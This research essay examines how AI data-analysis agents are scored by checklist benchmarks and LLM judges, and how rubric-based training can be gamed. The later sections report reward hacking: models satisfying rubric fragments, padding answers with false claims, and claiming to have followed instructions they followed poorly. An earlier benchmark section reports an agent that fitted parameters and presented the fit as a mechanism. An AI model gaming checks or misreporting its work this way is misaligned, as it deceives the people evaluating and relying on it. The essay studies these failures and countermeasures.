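The last column gives the range across four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenScience and DeepSeek Harness. All four ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the comparison is between the software around the model. Their total scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, and no two agents had statistically significantly different scores.

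The total for a task is

score = 0.6 × best claim + 0.2 × second-best claim + bonuses − penalties

A claim with full marks for auditability and novelty and nothing for the other four dimensions would get 55 points. Two such claims would contribute 0.8 × 55 = 44 points to the total. The agents' two best claims contributed between 43.3 and 44.6 points on average. They didn't earn their points in exactly this way, but their claims were roughly at the level of well-documented new observations that the agents had hardly tested. The remaining 15 points or so came from two bonuses, one of up to 10 points for reporting several decent claims and one of up to 10 for covering two findings of the original study. The second bonus means that even this method uses a short hidden list, although the list carries little weight.

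The near-zero result for other datasets is partly due to the benchmark's design. Some tasks come with a single block of data and no natural second source. Half of the ten points also depend on showing that, before seeing the new data, the agent fixed its criteria and kept discovery separate from validation. This is hard to prove in one continuous session. But agents rarely set data aside even in the many tasks where they could have split it, which Yang and colleagues consider the most important reason for the result.

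This approach would suit the stroke-risk finding because it doesn't require anyone to have thought of stroke risk beforehand. The counts of heart failure and diabetes come straight from a query, so the claim would score well on auditability. To score higher, the agent would have to check, for instance, whether the pattern holds if it counts each diagnosis once per year instead of once per admission.

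The drawback is that this approach relies on an LLM judge again. This judge has more information than most because it can look at the agent's analyses and result files, and its questions are much narrower than "how insightful is this report?". But some questions still require judgement. For example, to decide whether an agent tested the main competing explanation, the judge must first decide what that explanation is. The judge was a compressed version of GLM-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, and it made about 21,000 item-level decisions on 724 claims. Yang and colleagues haven't yet compared these decisions with those of humans or a second judge, though they plan to do both. Until then, it's hard to know whether agents really earn only about an eighth of the points for control testing or whether the judge is missing some of their controls.

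None of the six dimensions measures whether a claim is worth making. An agent could get an excellent score by rigorously showing that a patient had slightly more blood tests on Mondays. This finding might even count as novel, since there may be nothing about it in the literature.

### Data with a known truth

Researchers who generate the data can check whether a claim is true without a judge's opinion. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had people explore synthetic datasets with a visualization tool and report their insights. The researchers compared these insights with the known truth about the data and found that more than 60% were false.

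Checking insights against the data generator works for any reported insight, unlike the scoring in InsightBench. If the generator draws two columns independently, any relationship an analyst reports between them is noise, whether or not the checklist includes it.

The false insights come from looking at many things and remembering the striking ones. Suppose an analyst makes k independent comparisons in data with no real patterns, and each has a 5% chance of looking meaningful by accident. The chance of at least one false discovery is

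1 − 0.95^k

which is 64% for 20 comparisons and 92% for 50. An agent that explores a database for fifty turns is in much the same position. Its report contains the patterns that stood out, and a reader can't see how many others it looked at. A simple statistic that the agent merely read off the table, such as the number of admissions, doesn't have this problem, but a claim that one thing goes with another does.

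The usual safeguard is to test each insight on fresh data. Zgraggen and colleagues got similar results without a second dataset by accounting for every comparison, including those that led to no insight. That requires working out what people were looking for in each chart, but it should be easier with agents because the log contains every query. After 50 comparisons, the simplest correction would be to credit a claimed relationship only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 50 = 0.001.

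Synthetic data can't be used to judge whether a true insight is useful, and it contains only the complexity its generator puts in. A medical dataset in which every relationship is known has to leave out most of what makes real patients complicated. The 60% figure also comes from people using charts in 2018, so it provides little evidence of how often current agents are wrong.

Simulators offer a compromise. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 unsolved or partly solved problems from fields such as neuroscience and fusion research. The agent runs experiments, mostly in simulators, and submits an explanation of what it observed and a program that implements the explanation. The benchmark runs the program on held-out data to measure its predictive accuracy. Separately, two language models answer 306 yes-or-no questions, written by domain experts, about whether the explanation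 supports particular insights. An explanation that violates the field's basic assumptions gets a combined score of zero.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Predictive accuracy doesn't depend on a list of insights, so an agent that discovers a mechanism no expert had in mind still scores higher if the mechanism predicts the held-out data well. The two best agents nearly match the human scientists on predictive accuracy but have much lower insight scores. Geng and colleagues think this is because the agents optimize for fit and neglect understanding, and the experts who read the experiment logs found several cases of this. In one, the agent adjusted the strength of a connection between neurons until the output matched, then presented the result as a mechanism.

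The insight questions favor the human baseline because they draw partly on what human scientists have already learned about these problems, and the baseline is those same scientists' current progress. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that took a different route and learned something else would get no credit for it. The 27-point gap between people and Claude Fable 5.1 therefore reflects differences in both understanding and the route taken, which the benchmark can't separate.

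The judges can also run their own experiments to see what follows from an explanation, which complicates grading further. Without access to the simulators, they credited Claude Fable 5.1 with 22.7% of the insights instead of 42.4%. Nearly half of its score thus depends on consequences that the judges worked out, much as GPT-5 mini works out the moods in GLOBEM. Expert reviews of some submissions also suggest that the judges were too generous.

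Researchers could apply the predictive half to the company filings in DDR-Bench. They could hold back the latest year, ask the agent to turn its main findings into forecasts, and compare these with what happened. The claim about AEP's debt could then receive credit. The method would help little in the case of the woman with cancer, because where her tumour began is a fact about the past.

### Auditing fifty claims

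For real data, the most practical option is probably to keep the checklist and check a random sample of everything else. The example below shows how this could work for one long report on a company, using invented numbers.

The checklist has 10 items and the report supports 6 of them, so recall is 60%. The researchers then split the report into separate claims and merge duplicates so that repetition can't improve the result. Suppose this leaves 150 claims, of which 10 concern items on the checklist and 140 are unlisted.

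An auditor draws 50 of the 140 at random and tries to confirm each one in the database. A program can do part of this by rerunning the agent's saved queries and comparing the numbers, but that catches only misreported results. If the agent joined the wrong tables, the rerun will reproduce the mistake. For important claims, someone should therefore write a new query without looking at the agent's. At three minutes per claim, the sample takes two and a half hours.

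Say 40 of the 50 claims are true, or 80%. For a sample of n claims from a total of N, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The first part is 5.7 percentage points. The second part is 0.80, because the auditor has checked more than a third of all the unlisted claims. Multiplying them gives a standard error of 4.6 points. The 95% margin is therefore about 9 points either way, so the report contains roughly 100 to 124 true unlisted claims. If the 50 checked claims had come from a very large pool, the margin would be 11 points, or 14 in the worst case, when half of the claims are true.

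Checking whether a claim is true is easier than judging whether it is useful. To judge usefulness, two financial analysts could also go through the sample and mark which true claims an investor would want to know. If both mark the same 15 of the 50 claims, an estimated 30% are useful, with a margin of about 10 points. That is 42 useful claims in the whole report, give or take 14. The analysts will disagree about some claims, and the share they disagree on is worth publishing too.

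These numbers also put an upper limit on the checklist's coverage. If the report contains about 42 useful insights that aren't on the list, the data must contain at least 52, counting the 10 on the list. The list then covers at most 10/52 of them, or 19%. Allowing for sampling error, the limit is between 15% and 26%. The true coverage could be far lower, since the audit can't find insights that both the list and the agent missed.

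Adding the results into one score would be a mistake, because an agent could do well on recall and badly in the audit, or the other way round. A sample of 50 is too small to rank agents that are close together. If a second agent's report has 70% true claims instead of 80%, the margin on the difference is almost 14 points. Drawing 5 claims from each of 100 companies would be better for a ranking. That gives 500 claims per agent and a margin of about 3.5 points, or somewhat more because one bad query can spoil several claims about the same company. Checking the claims would take about 25 hours per agent.

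Researchers could add the 15 useful claims from the sample to the next version of the company's checklist and regrade old runs against it. They should first audit several different agents, because a checklist expanded only with one agent's discoveries will favour that agent.

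## What happens when agents are tuned to a checklist

A checklist that omits most valid insights can still rank agents correctly if each agent finds listed and unlisted insights at similar rates. Tuning an agent to the checklist makes this less likely. Developers who keep the highest-scoring version of an agent, or train a model with the score as its reward, favour changes that help with the listed kinds of fact, regardless of how those changes affect the rest of the agent's analysis.

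In the earlier example of a patient with 40 valid insights and a 10-item checklist, an agent might find 5 of the 10 listed insights and 15 of the 30 unlisted ones before tuning, then 8 listed and 9 unlisted afterward. Its score rises from 50% to 80%, but its total falls from 20 insights to 17. Because there are three times as many unlisted insights as listed ones, a loss of one percentage point on the unlisted insights cancels a gain of three on the listed ones. Tuning also doesn't discourage false claims, because they don't lower recall.

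Even when American Electric Power's ten items are hidden, an agent's developers can learn from other companies' checklists what such lists usually cover, because GPT-5 mini extracted them all from the same kinds of text. An agent that always writes a paragraph on regulation and another on what drove profit will match checklist items for companies it has never seen.

### EvoOntology's added layer

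*EvoOntology*, the September 2026 study that supplied the newer 10-K results, is mainly about an add-on that sits between an agent and a database. An agent studying a company's debt has to work out which of the 10-K database's thousands of fields are relevant. The add-on stores concepts such as debt, the fields that correspond to each one, rules for using them, and evidence from the data for each entry. The agent gets a short summary at the start and looks up the rest with two tools.

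A builder agent creates the first version by proposing concepts and running queries to confirm that the data contain them. A second agent then studies past runs for recurring problems and proposes edits. In one card-game database, for example, the first version didn't explain the column for a card's legal status, so the agent had to rediscover that a card can be banned in one game format and allowed in another. The edit added a definition of the column and a rule that any search for banned cards must specify the format.

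The researchers run the agent on validation cases with and without each edit, and keep the edit only if it raises the score by a set margin. They split the benchmark in half, then use 70% of one half to build and edit the layer and the other 30% for validation. Then they freeze the layer and test it on the other half. They repeat the process with the halves swapped and average the two results. If they split the 100 companies this way, each decision about an edit is based on 15 companies with about 127 items.

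The table gives recall from final reports, averaged over GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Version | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 69.5% |
| Plain agent with records of past runs | 75.8% |
| First version of the layer | 81.8% |
| Edited layer, keeping every edit | 78.3% |
| Edited layer, keeping only edits that raise the score | 89.5% |

Keeping every edit lowered the score by 11.2 points and left the layer worse than the first version. So the editing agent couldn't reliably predict which edits would help, and the last 7.7 points of the gain depended on selecting edits by their checklist score. The same four models' insight scores on InsightBench rose by only about one point on average.

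### Better access, or a better idea of what the lists ask

The layer might help agents find facts in the database that they couldn't locate before. It might also steer them towards the topics that checklists tend to cover. Both would raise the score, but only the first would also help agents find insights that aren't on the checklist.

The first version's gain of 12.3 points would be much more impressive if the builder had no access to the checklist questions. The builder had the raw data and a "training workload" but no gold answers, and it took its concepts from the entities, metrics and operations that recurred in the workload. The paper doesn't specify what the workload contained for DDR-Bench, where Liu and colleagues pair each start prompt with a checklist. It may have contained only the start prompts, which give little more than company names, or also the checklist questions, which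 would have revealed the topics the checklists cover.

The editing agent had more information, because it studied the outcomes of past runs, and the natural measure of an outcome on DDR-Bench is the checklist score. The researchers never used answers or feedback from the test half, so individual test items couldn't leak, but the agent could still have learned what kinds of item to expect.

Several results support the explanation that the layer gives agents better access to the data. On BIRD, a benchmark where the agent turns a question into a database query, the layer raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points across six models. BIRD checks whether the query returns the right rows, so writing about popular topics can't help there. Runs on the 10-K data also shortened from 14.6 turns to 8.4, which would fit with agents spending less time looking for fields. When the researchers put the layer's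 text directly into the prompt, final-report scores fell for all four models, by 15 points for Claude Sonnet 5. If the layer were mainly a list of topics to cover, reading it should have helped, although the long prompt may have distracted the models.

Better access alone doesn't easily explain why recall from final reports rose by 20 points while recall from per-turn insights rose by only about 9. Per-turn insights record what an agent finds during the run, which is where better access should help. The agents must also have changed what they wrote in their final reports, perhaps by combining their findings better or covering more of the usual topics. Shorter runs produce fewer per-turn insights, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

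The flat InsightBench result fits both explanations. The benchmark's tables are small, so better access can't improve much, and its goals already hint at what to look for.

A third explanation is that the layer adapted to each model's habits. The researchers evolved a separate layer for each model and then swapped them. With layers evolved for other models, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 72.5%, which was 8.8 points lower than with its own layer and the same as with no layer. GPT-5.5 kept more of its gain, about 12 of 27 points. A good description of the database or knowledge of what the checklists cover should help any model. Edits to the lookup tools also produced 57% of the gain from editing, which suggests that much of the editing fitted the layer to a particular model's habits.

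An agent with better access to the listed facts could still miss more of the unlisted ones, and the checklist score wouldn't show it. After five rounds of accepted edits, GPT-5.6 Sol's layer contained 80 concepts. If none of them concerned dividends, an agent that now stops after eight turns might be less likely to come across a problem with dividends than one that searched the database for fifteen.

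### A test with new checklists

Researchers could separate better access from adaptation to the old checklists by writing new ones for the same companies from different text. They could use analysts' reports, or sections of the annual reports that Liu and colleagues left out, and have a different model extract the facts. Experts would still need to confirm that the tables support each fact. Researchers could then use both the old and new lists to grade the same saved reports, written with and without the layer.

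Suppose plain agents support 50% of the new items. With the layer, that share might rise to close to 70% if the layer mainly improves access, but only to 53% if it mainly teaches agents what the old lists cover. These results would be easy to tell apart with 800 new items, because the margin of error on the gain would be about 5 points, or somewhat more since items about the same company overlap.

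The new lists would have to cover topics that the old ones neglect, such as dividends and cash flow. Otherwise an agent that had merely adapted to the old lists would do well on the new ones too. Rebuilding the layer from the start prompts alone would also show how much of the gain remains when the builder definitely hasn't seen the checklist questions.

### Checklists as training rewards

Unlike EvoOntology, which leaves the model unchanged, training uses checklist scores to adjust the model's weights. Typically, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. No published experiments seem to do this with hidden fact checklists for database exploration, so the evidence comes from related tasks, where the lists often mix facts with advice and style.

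Training on checklists can work well. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a model to write checklists for 130,000 user instructions, then trained a small Qwen model to prefer whichever of two answers scored higher on them. This was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, but all four also grade with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics in general.

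The closest experiment to data exploration avoids that problem by testing the model on something other than a checklist. Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, trained a small model to investigate alerts about suspicious network traffic. At each point in a recorded investigation, three larger models proposed what to do next, another model extracted the insights that those proposals were after, and a panel of models ranked the insights by importance. The small model earned a reward for questions that targeted insights on the list. With K insights, the one in position k had a weight proportional to

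(K + 1 − k)²

so the first of ten insights carried 26% of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weights.

The model had to tell real attacks from false alarms. On one set of attacks, its F1 was 0.869, against 0.810 with equal weights and 0.701 for an untrained GPT-5 mini. Randomising the order of importance also lowered the score, so knowing which insights mattered most helped. But the reward depended only on what a question was about. The researchers acknowledge that unsupported claims could earn credit and that irrelevant ones were not penalised. Here, comparing the model's answers with the true labels would show whether that had done serious harm, but a free-form report on a patient has no such labels.

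### How models game a list

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between fooling the checker and exploiting gaps in the checklist. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak checker (GPT-4o mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had a panel of three frontier models recheck the results.

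On medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a compound criterion, and another 21% went to answers that were merely on the right topic. In DDR-Bench, a sentence such as "tax and regulatory matters affected earnings" could wrongly earn credit in both ways, because four of American Electric Power's ten items involve the same tax rulings.

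A strong checker didn't prevent the model from exploiting gaps in the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kinds of judge preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when grading without it. After training, answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, while under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. They show only a correlation between this imbalance and the decline in quality, but the imbalance is even greater in a checklist scored on recall alone.

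Fact items have this problem too. About half of the rubric weight was for specific assertions, such as how plasma volume changes in pregnancy, and these assertions are similar to DDR-Bench's items. The model satisfied more of them after training, but answers that satisfied more of them also tended to contain slightly more false claims.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes some of the damage to adding up scores across criteria. Training on medical checklists raised a model's score on that type of criterion from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

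The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore make up for missing the main point by mentioning a few extra items.

### Which countermeasures worked

The same study tested several changes to the reward. The table gives scores on the type of criterion used in training and on the physicians' separate criteria.

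| Training reward | Checklist score | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. With grouping, a model could no longer earn points for isolated fragments. For a company, one group might require an agent to report that profit rose, identify the main reason and note whether that reason will recur. None of the rewards brought the model back to its untrained level on the physicians' criteria, although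 the untrained model's cautious answers missed much of what was on the checklists.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly removed 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth gaming. A stronger judge scored the answers throughout training. On science questions, its score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% with the full list, but ended near 53% with dropout. The two peaks differed by only about two points, so stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. But knowing when to stop requires a second measure, because the score from the checker used in training kept rising.

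Another option is to change the checklist during training. Shao and colleagues had a model compare the latest answers and write new criteria, including ones that penalized tricks it noticed, such as copying retrieved text word for word to look well sourced. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria in response to the model's errors, and it explicitly rewards support for the content. For a data agent, that could mean crediting a finding only if a saved query supports it.

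Developers can also look for loopholes before training. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write deliberately bad answers whose faults the list might miss, turn those faults into new criteria, and remove criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. Training on the resulting rubrics gave HealthBench results 4.5% better than training on rubrics from the next-best method. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs faulty rubrics before training.

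Adding a single criterion to a checklist sometimes helps. In the 2025 study of user instructions, early checklist training led some models to write overviews of an answer instead of actually answering. The researchers then added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

Programs are harder to fool than language models on requirements that code can check. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found that training with one accurate rubric-based grader produced a model that wrote that it had followed the instructions but followed them less well than before training. Their own grader runs code to check requirements such as word counts.
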